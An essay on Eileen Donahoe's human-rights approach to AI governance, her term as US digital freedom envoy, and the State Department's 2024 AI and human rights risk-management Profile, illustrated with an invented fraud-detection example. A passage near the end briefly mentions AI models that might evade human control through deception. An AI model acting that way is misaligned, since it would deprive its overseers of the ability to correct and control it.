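# Eileen Donahoe as US Special Envoy for Digital Freedom and the State Department's Guidance on AI and Human Rights

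## The case for governing AI by existing human rights, before 2023

Eileen Donahoe is an American lawyer and diplomat who became the US State Department's first Special Envoy and Coordinator for Digital Freedom in September 2023. For more than ten years before that, she had argued that the human rights states agreed on after the Second World War also apply to digital technology. In 2019 she extended the argument to artificial intelligence, saying that governments and companies should judge AI by those rights rather than by newly written ethics codes. In 2024 the bureau where she worked published guidance that asks AI developers to do something close to this.

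### Career before the envoy's post

Donahoe studied law at Stanford and worked early in her career as a technology litigator at Fenwick & West, a Silicon Valley firm, according to *Eileen Donahoe*, a biography from CISAC, Stanford's security-studies centre. She also earned a doctorate in ethics and social theory. Her 2006 dissertation, according to the Wikipedia article *Eileen Donahoe*, was about humanitarian military intervention, where a moral case for acting can conflict with the rule of law. In her later writing on AI, she firmly supports relying on law that states have already accepted.

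President Obama nominated Donahoe in November 2009 as ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. She was the first American to hold the post, and she served from 2010 to 2013, according to RightsCon's conference biography *Eileen Donahoe*. Inside Privacy's *UN Human Rights Council Addresses Human Rights on the Internet* (2012) explains that the General Assembly created the Council, which has 47 elected member states, in 2006 to replace the Commission on Human Rights.

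The Geneva event most relevant to AI was the Council's adoption of its first resolution on rights online, on 5 July 2012. The UN Human Rights Council's *The promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2012) has five short operative paragraphs, and the first states the central principle that "the same rights that people have offline must also be protected online". The United States was one of six core sponsors, with Sweden, Brazil, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey. Donahoe told reporters that rights online "are as real as human rights in the off-line world", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *New UN Human Rights Council Resolution On Internet Rights* (2012).

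The states agreed broadly while the text stayed general, but less so once it became more specific. All 47 members backed the resolution, including China and Cuba, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Council passes resolution to protect Internet speech* (2012), but the Council adopted it without a vote. Seidler, who took part in the drafting sessions for the Internet Society, wrote in *The United Nations Human Rights Council and the Internet Society* (2012) that to reach consensus, the sponsors deliberately left out any mention of limits on rights, because some delegations wanted to "balance" expression against security and other aims. The Council later passed a third resolution in the same series, again by consensus, but China dissociated itself from two of its paragraphs, as APC, an association of internet-rights groups, reported.

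After Geneva, Donahoe became director of global affairs at Human Rights Watch, specializing in digital rights and internet governance. She then co-founded and ran the Global Digital Policy Incubator at Stanford. Its staff work on how existing human rights law applies to digital technology, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Eileen Donahoe Appointed by White House as Inaugural Special Envoy* (2023). She has also sat on a human-rights advisory board at Microsoft, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Eileen Donahoe*.

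### The rights, the duties of companies and the NIST framework

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948, with 48 states in favour, none against and eight abstaining. Of its 30 articles, Articles 3 to 21 cover civil and political rights such as life, fair trial, privacy and free expression, and Articles 22 to 27 cover economic, social and cultural rights such as work and education. The Declaration is a "common standard of achievement", not a treaty. Binding force came with two covenants of 1966, one for each group of rights. *The International Bill of Human Rights*, a UN fact sheet on all three documents, points out that most of the rights have limits. Under Article 29 of the Declaration, a state may restrict them by law to protect other people's rights, public order or the general welfare in a democratic society.

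A covenant binds only the states that ratify it. China ratified the economic and social covenant in 2001, but it has not ratified the civil and political one, which it signed in 1998, according to CECC's *International Human Rights Materials*, a list kept by a US commission on China. The civil and political covenant's guarantees of privacy and free expression therefore do not bind one of the main countries that build AI.

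The covenants also place their duties on states, while companies build most AI. The UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (UNGPs), which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, during Donahoe's time there, address that gap. Under the UNGPs, states must protect people against abuse by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims need access to remedy. The principles also call for each company to carry out human-rights due diligence, the continuing process of finding, preventing, reducing and accounting for the harm it may do to people's rights.

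Under the UNGPs, a company that sells software for sorting job applications would first assess the harm its product does or might do, and consult the people it might affect, including applicants who never chose to use it. It would then act on the findings by giving a named part of the company the responsibility and the budget to change the product. It would track whether the change worked, using indicators and feedback from applicants, and communicate the results outside the company in enough detail for others to judge them. Remedy is a separate duty alongside these four steps. If the company finds that it caused or contributed to harm, it should help put the harm right, for instance through an apology, restitution or compensation. If it cannot address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe, as measured by the harm's scale, its scope and how far it can be undone.

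The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) comes from a different tradition, that of engineering standards and corporate risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it on the instruction of Congress and published it in January 2023, after 18 months of work and about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, by NIST's own count. Nobody has to use it. It treats risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and it sorts an organisation's work into four functions, which the law firm Jones Day summarised in Jones Day's *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework* (2023):

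- Govern: set up the people, rules and processes that make the organisation attend to risk.
- Map: identify the risks of a system and the wider circumstances that give rise to them.
- Measure: analyse, benchmark and monitor those risks.
- Manage: regularly assign resources to the risks that the organisation has mapped and measured.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) calls its approach "rights-preserving", but it lets each organisation decide, within existing law, how much risk to tolerate. Under the UNGPs, by contrast, a company should address all the harm it does to people's rights and can choose only which harms to address first. NIST also invited others to write "profiles" that apply the framework to particular settings, and the State Department published one in July 2024.

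### The 2019 argument

Donahoe set out her position on AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* in April 2019 and written with Megan MacDuffee Metzger, a researcher at the Incubator. Donahoe and Metzger (2019) begin with harms that were already visible. States can use facial recognition to watch everyone. Systems trained on biased data can produce biased results that appear objective. Several US jurisdictions were using AI in sentencing, parole and decisions on social services, sometimes without the responsible officials understanding why "the algorithm" had decided as it did. An official who cannot explain a decision cannot properly answer for it, which Donahoe and Metzger consider a problem for democracy as well as for the person concerned.

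Companies and experts had responded with ethics codes. Google and Microsoft had published AI principles, as had groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which issued the Asilomar Principles. Donahoe and Metzger give these efforts credit but object that a code guides only the organisations that sign up to it, so other companies and governments can ignore it.

In their view, human rights do better on four counts. Human rights put the person at the centre, so an assessment of an AI system has to begin with its effects on people. They are broad, covering both substance (privacy, equality) and procedure (fair hearings, remedies). They assign duties to states, which must protect rights, and to companies, which must respect them, and the UNGPs describe what a company should do. They also have wide legitimacy, after seventy years in treaties, constitutions and national laws.

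To show the breadth, Donahoe and Metzger match articles of the Universal Declaration to worries about AI:

| Articles | Right | Worry about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal protection and non-discrimination | Biased data and unfair machine decisions, especially where governments rely on them |
| 3 | Life and personal security | Autonomous weapons that move beyond human control, and an arms race to build them |
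| 8 to 11 | Effective remedy and due process | Opaque or unfair decisions for which nobody answers |
| 12 | Privacy | Loss of privacy and of protection for personal data |
| 19 | Opinion, expression and access to information | Algorithms that moderate content and select what people see |
| 20 and 21 | Assembly, association and democratic participation | Effects on human agency, civic groups and democratic processes |
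| 23 and 25 | Work and an adequate standard of living | Automation that displaces workers |

Some human rights fit the problems AI raises more closely than others. Due process fits an automated parole decision almost exactly, because the prisoner can ask for reasons, a hearing and a correction. The right to work applies much more loosely to automation, and Donahoe and Metzger say only that it can "guide" decisions about displaced workers. They also grant that governments are not solely responsible for fulfilling it.

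They also make a tactical argument, which may be the most persuasive part of the case. If states negotiated a new global framework for AI in the politics of the time, it would probably offer less protection than the existing one, because authoritarian governments would have a say in it. They therefore favor keeping the commitments states have already made, which the 2012 resolution extended to the internet.

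Donahoe and Metzger see the remaining task as applying existing norms. They call for openness about how algorithms select information, care in what governments buy, and "human rights by design", which means assessing a product's effect on rights while engineers are still building it. They point to Microsoft's impact assessments as a model, and want real consequences for governments and companies that fail to comply. They describe the need for new rules and regulations as urgent, and deny only that those rules need a new moral foundation.

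Others reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Saslow and Lorenz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, argued that a focus on rights brings more accountability and more obligations than a focus on ethics. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has described human rights as an existing and flexible baseline that most AI governance work overlooked. It also noted that some ethics documents include human rights, and that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics puts them first among its values, so the two approaches differ less than the 2019 article suggests.

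### Objections

Donahoe and Metzger concede that states interpret and implement the norms in "vastly different ways", and they do not claim that any state fully complies. They reply that even governments that break the rules tend to defend themselves in the language of human rights, and that this shows how much standing the norms have. A sceptic can read the same behaviour as cooptation, where a government or company borrows the vocabulary and carries on as before. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su, 2022) lists cooptation among its key terms, along with "AI nationalism" and "regulatory arbitrage" (moving work to wherever the rules are loosest). The history of the internet resolutions gives the sceptic some support. States that agree privacy is a right may still disagree about what a particular camera network may do.

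Engineers have a different objection, that the norms are too vague to build to. Article 2 prohibits discrimination, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a hiring model should select equal shares of two groups or make equally many mistakes about each, and a model often cannot do both. Donahoe and Metzger accept that applying the norms to AI "will take more work" and want computer scientists and lawyers to do it together. Technical frameworks had not solved the problem either. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that experts had no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risk. Human rights can help a team identify which harms to look for and whom to ask, but they will rarely provide a numerical threshold for failing a product.

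Weak enforcement is the more serious problem, at least for companies. The UNGPs create no new obligations in international law and leave legal liability largely to national courts and legislatures. The UN's Human Rights Committee hears complaints from individuals under the civil and political covenant, but only against states that have accepted the procedure, and only after the person has tried every remedy at home. A job applicant rejected by a private firm's software cannot bring a case against the firm there. Defenders of the rights-based approach reply that ethics codes are weaker still, and that states can turn the norms into law whenever they choose, as the UNGPs themselves allow by recommending a mix of voluntary and mandatory measures. Some states have since done so. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* points to the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights,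 both from 2024, though the group also warns in the piece that the rights-based approach is under threat. But the reply concedes much of the objection, because if the norms bind companies only after a legislature acts, their wide legitimacy is a reason to pass laws and cannot replace them.

AI can also harm a society more than any one person in it. If a recommendation system makes public debate a little worse for millions of users, no single user loses much, and it is hard to say who would claim a remedy, or for what. A framework that starts from the individual fits such cases poorly, though human rights law does offer some collective protections. Both covenants open with the right of peoples to self-determination, the civil and political covenant protects minorities, and Articles 20 and 21 of the Declaration concern things that people can only do together. Still, NIST's list of what AI can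 harm is longer and includes communities, society, the environment and the planet, so its risk framework covers collective harm more fully than the 2019 article does.

The article offers even less on the most extreme risks. Donahoe and Metzger mention the fear that machines will come to control society, but set it aside because it concerns artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning), which they say "does not yet exist and may never exist". That doubt seems dated at the end of 2026, when AI systems carry out long professional tasks on their own and solve famous open problems in mathematics. The right to life in Article 3 would be the natural starting point for such risks, but Donahoe and Metzger apply it only to weapons.

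## The envoy's office and its diplomacy, September 2023 to December 2024

### The post

President Biden created the post of Special Envoy and Coordinator for Digital Freedom and appointed Donahoe to it, effective 5 September 2023. She took leave from Stanford to fill it. Media Rights Agenda's *U.S. President Biden Appoints Eileen Donahoe Special Envoy and Coordinator* reports that Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the appointment on 11 September. Nextgov's *Eileen Donahoe tapped for State Dept. digital freedom envoy* gives the announced remit as advancing American priorities on "online freedoms, digital inclusion and information integrity". Digital inclusion means getting people online on fair terms. Information integrity, the most contested of the three, means keeping public information reliable enough for people to trust. The list does not include AI, but in a statement published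 by the Freeman Spogli Institute, Donahoe put AI governance first when she described what was at stake in the job.

The envoy worked in the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy. Blinken planned the bureau around international cyberspace security, international digital policy and digital freedom, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Nathaniel Fick, a former Marine and software executive, ran it as ambassador at large and called Donahoe the department's "chief advocate" for the three aims in the remit.

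"Advocate" describes the job fairly well. The announcement set out aims rather than powers, and the State Department conducts foreign policy, so its envoy could persuade and convene but could not regulate an American AI company or direct a domestic agency. Fick (2023), in *Statement for the Record*, told the Senate that his team led technology diplomacy with "external, international audiences", while a colleague handled the department's own use of AI. Donahoe's office shared the subject abroad with the US Agency for International Development, which led on AI in poorer countries, and with the State Department's separate bureau for human rights. Donahoe needed clearance for public remarks, though she said in 2024 that she had never had to give up her "true north".

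Donahoe held the post for about fifteen months, until 13 December 2024 according to her Wikipedia article, which cites the State Department. Some accounts extend her term into 2025.

### What Donahoe argued in office

A month after starting, Donahoe spoke in Kyoto at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on how to run the internet. The programme, Internet Governance Forum's *The Declaration for the Future of the Internet* (2023), lists her for the closing part of a half-day session on 8 October. The declaration is a political statement in which governments promise, among other things, to protect human rights online and the free flow of information. The available account of her remarks, Digital Watch's *The Declaration for the Future of the Internet* (2023), is a software-generated summary of the transcript, so it shows her themes but not her exact words. According to the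 summary, she wanted governments to turn the principles into policy, and she acknowledged a tension between what governments do at home and what they promote abroad. She also feared that the engineers who keep the internet running would lose their separate voice in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology that states were then preparing.

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, listed Donahoe as a speaker at its 2023 conference on disinformation and at its Global Forum on Democracy. On 6 June 2024, she appeared on a panel in Washington with Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare. Freedom House's *Project Galileo 10th Anniversary* (2024) gives the date, and Cloudflare's *Project Galileo presents* (2024) contains the transcript.

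Her brief remarks on AI at the panel matched the 2019 article. She said AI governance might become "its own layer of international governance", in which case "it still has to be rights respecting" and open to companies, civil society and engineers as well as governments. She did not say how anyone would check that it met these conditions. She also thought democracies had "a little bit overdone" the talk of technology's risks and had lost sight of how much people now depend on the internet to exercise their rights. Seven weeks later her bureau published the Profile, a guide to managing AI's risks to human rights. The Profile is compatible with her remarks, since she wanted governments to weigh benefits and risks together, but in June she emphasized the benefits.

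Her most developed argument concerned disinformation. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration protects the freedom to hold opinions and to seek, receive and impart information. Donahoe complained that many people in American technology think only of the freedom to impart information, and only of users. She argued that protecting the integrity of information serves free expression, because people who cannot find reliable information are badly placed to form opinions or take part in a democracy, and that a platform that chooses to promote authoritative sources is using its own freedom of expression. She said "we are co-chairing" an OECD initiative built on this idea.

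The argument widens the usual American debate, and the text of Article 19 supports it. However, the argument leaves open who decides which sources are authoritative. Users keep some choice between platforms if each company decides for itself. But if a government pressures the companies, the same reasoning could justify much of what Article 19 is meant to prevent.

Prince doubted that Americans could win the argument abroad, because no other country protects speech as broadly. He suggested arguing from the rule of law, which even authoritarian governments claim to respect. He said a state that blocks a website should at least publish the rule, apply it consistently and answer for it. Donahoe replied that American diplomats already avoid invoking the First Amendment abroad and rely on the Declaration and the civil and political covenant, "the international lingua franca". She called both universally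 applicable and said they have the status of international law. That overstates their legal force, since neither binds China as a treaty. Prince's alternative has a similar weakness, because a government can keep up legal forms without protecting rights. His own example was Russia's prosecution of Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in prison.

### Criticism at home

The tension Donahoe raised in Kyoto had already drawn criticism in the United States. When Blinken announced her appointment, a column in Texas Insider accused the administration of "advocating for freedom online abroad" while working on censorship at home. Its main evidence was a lawsuit in which Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals said that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The column quoted the trial judge, Terry Doughty, as calling this "the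 most massive attack against free speech in United States' history", but his ruling had made that judgement conditional on the plaintiffs' allegations being true.

The administration answered that officials had urged platforms to act responsibly on matters of public health and safety, and that the companies had made their own decisions. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an order against the officials, so it did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

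The ruling therefore did little to clear the administration, but it didn't prove the critics right. Donahoe's argument for information integrity doesn't rebut the critics, because it depends on the platforms choosing freely, which the plaintiffs denied.

### Digital solidarity

On 6 May 2024, the U.S. Department of State published the *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*, which set out the policy that the envoy's office served. The strategy accepts the critics' general point, though not their facts, in stating that the success of American diplomacy "depends in part on consistency and action at home".

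The strategy's central idea is digital solidarity, which the department used to mean that countries should work together on shared goals, support each other and help partners build technical capacity. Examples range from helping a government recover after a cyberattack to financing undersea cables and agreeing on compatible rules for data and AI. Under the strategy's three principles, American policy should offer a positive vision grounded in international law, including human rights law, build security and economic development into all its work, and use diplomacy across the whole range of technology, from cables to AI models. Of the four areas for action, the one closest to Donahoe's job is aligning "rights-respecting approaches to digital and data governance" with other countries. The document set American priorities for three to five years and did not bind other countries.

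Digital solidarity is meant as an alternative to digital sovereignty, the idea that each state should control the technology within its borders. On the June panel, Donahoe called such sovereignty a mirage for any country that also wants innovation and free expression. She said less connected countries had welcomed the American idea of digital solidarity, while Europeans were more doubtful. President Macron of France and Chancellor Scholz of Germany had just published an article in favour of European digital sovereignty.

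Prince thought it hard to deny that states may regulate networks on their own territory. He worried about states reaching further, and cited a French court that had ordered Cloudflare and others to block websites for users everywhere. Donahoe partly agreed. She distinguished the internet's technical architecture, which she said should stay global, from what people do on it, which governments may properly regulate. She did not settle where AI belongs in that division, but said it might become a layer of its own.

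In *Digital Solidarity in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Fang and Hwang (2024) interpret the strategy of digital solidarity as a retreat. They trace the term to a 2022 essay by Pablo Chavez, a technology policy expert, and compare it with the "freedom to connect" that Hillary Clinton promoted as secretary of state in 2010. Clinton's policy assumed that the internet would weaken dictatorships and that democracies would continue to dominate the technology. China disproved both assumptions. Donahoe has conceded much the same, saying that the 2012 internet resolution came from "a simpler time" when its supporters were naive about what authoritarian governments could block. In Fang and Hwang's reading, digital solidarity gives up on a single global network and unites allies around their own equipment and standards, so its norms are no longer universal and compete with those of rivals. They would prefer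 the United States to judge conduct rather than countries and to remain willing to work with China on technical standards.

This matters more for Donahoe's case than for most of the strategy, because she and Metzger had relied partly on the wide legitimacy of human rights. The norms would lose some of that legitimacy if other countries came to see them as the rules of an American bloc. The strategy does offer to work with any country committed to open and safe technology. It also gives a reason not to wait until everyone agrees, since it accuses China of trying to redefine "democracy" and "human rights" in the Global Digital Compact talks. Donahoe and Metzger had warned of that danger in 2019.

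### The coalition, the UN resolution and the treaty

The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments, founded in 2011, that coordinate their diplomacy on human rights online. By its own count, it had 41 members by 2024. Its joint statements are political promises that no court enforces. The United States chaired the coalition in 2023, and in March of that year Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman announced four priorities: protecting fundamental freedoms, resisting digital authoritarianism and spyware, making AI respect human rights, and promoting digital inclusion (DFRLab, *Wendy Sherman on the United States’ priorities as it takes the helm*). Sherman worried specifically about governments using AI to automate censorship. That week, the members also issued principles on how governments should use surveillance technology, which call for following the rule of law and collecting as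 little data as possible.

Donahoe had belonged to the Freedom Online Coalition's advisory network, but she joined the government two thirds of the way through the American year as chair. At the coalition's own sessions in Kyoto, Allison Peters of the human rights bureau spoke for the State Department. In its review of the year, as summarised by the coalition, the United States said that members had coordinated before UN talks on new technologies and on cybercrime, but that governments' human rights and cyber departments sometimes worked separately and the coalition still needed more members from outside the rich world. The State Department had the same division, with Peters and Donahoe in different bureaus.

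The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, without a vote, from an American draft. The resolution asks states not to use, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law. It also repeats the 2012 sentence that the same rights apply offline and online, and extends it to the whole life cycle of an AI system. These provisions are very close to what Donahoe had argued for in 2019. Every member state, including China, accepted the resolution, which was easier to agree on because it is not binding and leaves out military AI. Days before the adoption, the State Department briefed diplomats from 90 countries on AI. CDT, a digital-rights group whose chief executive took part, names Blinken among the speakers but not Donahoe.

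The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law goes further because it is a treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Deputy Secretary Richard Verma signed the convention for the United States in Vilnius in September 2024. The U.S. Department of State (2024) described it as a shared baseline for how governments use AI, covering accountability, non-discrimination, privacy and reliability, with minimum practices for managing risk and remedies for people whose rights are violated. The department's announcement does not mention Donahoe. The United States had not ratified the convention, so it was not yet bound by these duties. The convention is looser for private companies, because each state may either apply its obligations to them directly or address the risks through other measures.

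Later that month the Netherlands, which had taken over the coalition's chair, held a ministerial meeting in New York on governing AI by human rights (Freedom Online Coalition, *FOC UNGA 79 Ministerial Side-Event*, 2024). In his speech there, Blinken presented the UN resolution, the convention and a new joint statement by coalition members on their own use of AI as progress (U.S. Department of State, *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Freedom Online Coalition Ministerial Event*, 2024). All three are addressed mainly to governments and contain little about what a company building an AI model should do differently.

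## How the 2024 Profile joins AI risk management to human-rights due diligence

On 25 July 2024, two months before Blinken spoke in New York, the bureau published the Profile, formally the U.S. Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). It was the State Department's fullest advice to the people who build AI. The bureau wrote it for companies, governments and civil society groups and called it "non-binding", so nobody has to follow it or report whether they do.

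### Origin and purpose

The Profile was part of a rush of federal work on AI that began with an executive order President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. While the State Department was still preparing the guidance, Daniel Castro wrote in *State Department Risks Overlooking Potential of AI For Human Rights* that the order had called for it. But Section 11 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on American leadership abroad, does not mention a human-rights profile. There, Biden told the secretary of state to lead efforts towards an international framework for managing AI's risks. He also told the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) to work with NIST on a different document, the AI in Global Development Playbook, about applying the AI RMF outside the United States. The Profile fits the general instruction to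 work towards an international framework, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) lists it among the agencies' work under the order.

According to the White House, the State Department developed the Profile "in close coordination with" NIST and USAID. NIST's web page on its framework, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), links to the Profile. USAID's January 2024 request for public comments, *AI in Global Development Playbook*, included a question about how to protect human rights within "a risk-based approach to AI governance", which is also the Profile's subject.

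The Profile lists no authors, so Donahoe's role in it is unclear, but its reasoning is close to hers. The bureau gave three reasons for basing AI risk management on human rights: human rights apply everywhere and already serve as a shared language, they concern companies as well as governments, and many of AI's risks are risks to rights. Donahoe and Metzger had made all three points in 2019. The bureau could now also cite the UN resolution of March 2024 in support of the first.

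The Profile was meant to close a gap between engineers and human-rights specialists. Engineers often do not know human-rights concepts, and the bureau thought too few people were translating them. Human-rights specialists had methods for due diligence but little guidance on applying them to AI, and AI frameworks made little use of those methods. The Profile is meant to show engineers who already use the AI RMF where rights come into each step, and to show officials and campaigners which steps would address a particular harm.

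In the summer of 2024, the bureau also advertised a single three-year award of $3 million in the U.S. Department of State's *Building Capacity for Responsible, Inclusive, and Rights-Respecting Approaches to AI* (2024). The money came from a fund for countering Chinese influence, which fits Fang and Hwang's reading of American digital policy as a contest between blocs.

### Harms at each stage of development

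The bureau organised the possible harms by the life of an AI system, from planning to monitoring after release. For each stage, a table pairs an action or lapse with the harm it can cause later. Two of its five rows, shortened, look like this:

| Stage | Lapse | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and processing data | Developers do not check that the data are accurate, or they leave some groups underrepresented | Higher error rates for those groups, which can lead to unjustified arrests or to the denial of welfare benefits or credit |
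| Operating and monitoring | The organisation gives people no way to report errors and seek remedy | Unjust decisions stand and recur, and victims cannot get remedy |

This layout is useful because a harm usually appears long after its cause. Someone who loses a benefit encounters the problem at the end of the process, but the mistake may be in data that a different team collected years earlier.

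The table concentrates on the rights to privacy, equal protection, free expression, and peaceful assembly and association. The bureau called these illustrative, but the selection is narrower than Donahoe and Metzger's list, which also included the rights to life, work and an adequate standard of living.

### The recommended actions in an invented case

Suppose a government agency pays benefits to 100,000 people and buys a model from a software company to flag likely fraud. The numbers here are invented. In every group, 1% of recipients are committing fraud, and the model flags 90% of them. It also flags honest people, more often in a minority of 20,000 than among the other 80,000.

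| | Minority | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Committing fraud | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Fraud caught | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Honest recipients | 19,800 | 79,200 | 99,000 |
| Share of honest recipients flagged | 10% | 3.75% | 5% |
| Honest recipients flagged | 1,980 | 2,970 | 4,950 |

Most of the people flagged are honest, because honest recipients outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1. The minority makes up a fifth of recipients but receives 40% of the false accusations. The State Department had this kind of system in mind. Matt O'Shaughnessy, an adviser in its human rights bureau, listed deciding who is eligible for benefits as a use of AI that affects rights, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Risk & impact assessment of AI on human rights & democracy* (2024).

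Under the **Govern** function, the agency would publish a policy on how it protects human rights when it uses AI, and the software company would publish a commitment to respect them (Govern 4.1). Both organizations would make human-rights due diligence part of their ordinary risk management and arrange access to remedy in advance (Govern 1.4). The agency would also train its caseworkers to spot biased results (Govern 2.2), assess the risks of the software it buys (Govern 6.1) and plan how to withdraw the model if complaints revealed unacceptable harm (Govern 1.7).

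The bureau added an expectation for the company from the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, in which governments recommend standards of conduct to businesses. A company should try to prevent harm that is directly linked to its products through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to the harm. The software company was therefore expected to try to prevent the false accusations, rather than leave them to the agency.

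Much of the work under the Map function comes before anyone builds the model. The agency would consult recipients, including members of the minority, before design begins and at regular intervals afterwards (Map 1.2). It would set a narrow purpose (Map 1.1, 3.3), such as choosing cases for a caseworker to review, so that nobody later uses the scores to stop payments automatically. Then it would weigh the model's benefits (Map 3.1) against its costs (Map 3.2), with figures where feasible. It would also have to show that the model does the job better on the whole than alternatives that pose less risk to rights, including ones without AI.

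That comparison is the most demanding step in the Profile. If the agency checked 5,850 people at random, the same number the model flags, it would find fewer than 60 frauds instead of 900, so random checks are a weak alternative. Matching declared incomes against tax records might be a much stronger one, and the agency would have to try it before claiming that the model is better. It would also have to record the conditions that would make the model the better choice, such as continuing payments until a caseworker has reviewed the file.

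The bureau took the net-benefit test from M-24-10, a March 2024 White House budget office memorandum by Shalanda Young titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum set binding requirements for federal agencies' own use of AI, while the Profile offers the same test as advice to everyone.

**Measure.** Testing might not reveal the gap between the groups. Overall, the model classifies about 95% of recipients correctly and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Those figures look respectable, though a model that flagged nobody would be right 99% of the time. To find that the model wrongly flags 10% of honest recipients in one group and 3.75% in the other, the agency needs indicators that count errors by group (Measure 1.1) and has to use them to test for fairness and bias (Measure 2.11). People other than the model's front-line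 developers should take part (Measure 1.3), but the bureau's wording, "and/or independent assessors", allows a company to rely on its own staff from another team.

The Profile sets no limit on how large the gap in error rates can be. If the developers brought the minority's error rate down to 3.75%, they would avoid wrongly flagging about 1,240 honest people, though they might miss some fraud. Fraud is equally common in both groups here, so equal error rates would also make a flag equally reliable in both, and these two definitions of fairness would not conflict. Where the true rates of fraud differ, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both definitions, and the bureau gave no advice on which to prefer.

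Under the Manage function, once the agency knows about the gap, it would decide how urgently to treat it (Manage 1.2), tell the public and the affected communities about the errors (Manage 4.3) and run an office where people can seek redress (Manage 4.1). This last action is worded too narrowly, because the office is for "users" whose rights an AI system has harmed. The users of this model are caseworkers, and the people it harms don't use it. NIST had warned that harmed communities are not always a system's direct users. The bureau added that states should ensure remedies for any individual whom AI may have harmed, so a falsely accused recipient still has a claim on the government, but a company could read the action as a request for a customer help desk.

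### Where the two methods conflict

The AI RMF and the UNGPs can lead an organisation to address the same harms in a different order. Under the AI RMF's Manage 1.2, the organisation ranks risks by likelihood, impact and available resources. Under *Guiding Principle 24*, as reproduced by Global NAPs, it first addresses the most severe harms and those "where delayed response would make them irremediable", regardless of likelihood or cost.

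Suppose staff at the invented agency score harm in points. A false flag that delays a payment scores 10 points, so 4,950 of them total 49,500 points. In 20 of those cases the delay gets a family evicted, which adds 1,000 points per case, or 20,000 in all. If staff rank by likelihood and impact, the delays come first, particularly if the agency can shorten them cheaply. The evictions come first under Principle 24, because the agency can pay a late benefit but often cannot give a family its home back. The number of people affected also matters under the UNGPs, as part of scope, so the two methods will often agree, but they differ over harms that are rare and permanent.

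The bureau resolved this only partly. It quoted the OECD Guidelines, under which a company orders its actions by "severity and likelihood", a position between the other two. It also wanted "salient" human-rights risks to be among the high priorities and no "undue" ones to remain (Manage 1.3). Human-rights specialists use "salient" for the most severe risks, so they would move the evictions up the list. Because the Profile does not define the word, an engineer new to the subject, whom the bureau most wanted to help, might leave the evictions where they were.

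The net-benefit test is harder to reconcile with human rights, which exist partly to prevent harm to some people from being justified by larger benefits to others. Suppose each fraud caught saves $5,000 and each false accusation costs $500. The savings come to $4.5 million and the costs to about $2.5 million, so the model passes by about $2 million no matter how unequally the false accusations are distributed.

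Human rights law allows limits on most rights. In *The UNGP*, a draft legal commentary, Backer (2025) describes rights as inalienable but open to restriction for public morality, order and general welfare. Preventing fraud could qualify, but the government would have to justify restricting the particular right, and a $2 million surplus is not a reason for one group to bear 40% of the errors.

An organisation can reconcile the two requirements by treating the test as a minimum. It should not go ahead with a system that does more harm than good, and even a system that passes must leave no undue risk to anyone's rights. This is probably the best reading of the Profile, although the bureau never stated which requirement prevails.

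The AI RMF also has a stopping rule. Development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" when, for instance, severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present (quoted in NAIAC 2023, by a committee that advised the president on AI). If the agency discovered the evictions, this rule could require it to suspend the model, whatever the savings. But organisations set their own risk tolerance under the framework, so the agency would also decide when the harm was bad enough to stop.

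The Profile does not address catastrophic risks such as loss of human control over AI or the use of AI to kill large numbers of people. The administration knew of both dangers. The executive order defined a class of powerful models partly by whether they might help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or might evade human control through deception. The government's AI Safety Institute released draft guidelines on the misuse of such models in the same round of work, and the Profile's annex lists a separate guide from the University of California, Berkeley, for general-purpose AI. This division of labour was reasonable, but a company building the most capable models could work through all of the Profile's examples without encountering the largest threats to the right to life.

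### Reception in 2024

Before publication, Castro complained that the department would concentrate on harms and overlook the "risk of inaction". He thought missed chances to use AI for human rights were in many cases the greatest threat. AI can find signs of forced labour in satellite images, make personal tuition affordable and replace biased human decisions with less biased ones. If caution delays such uses, nobody counts the people who lose out.

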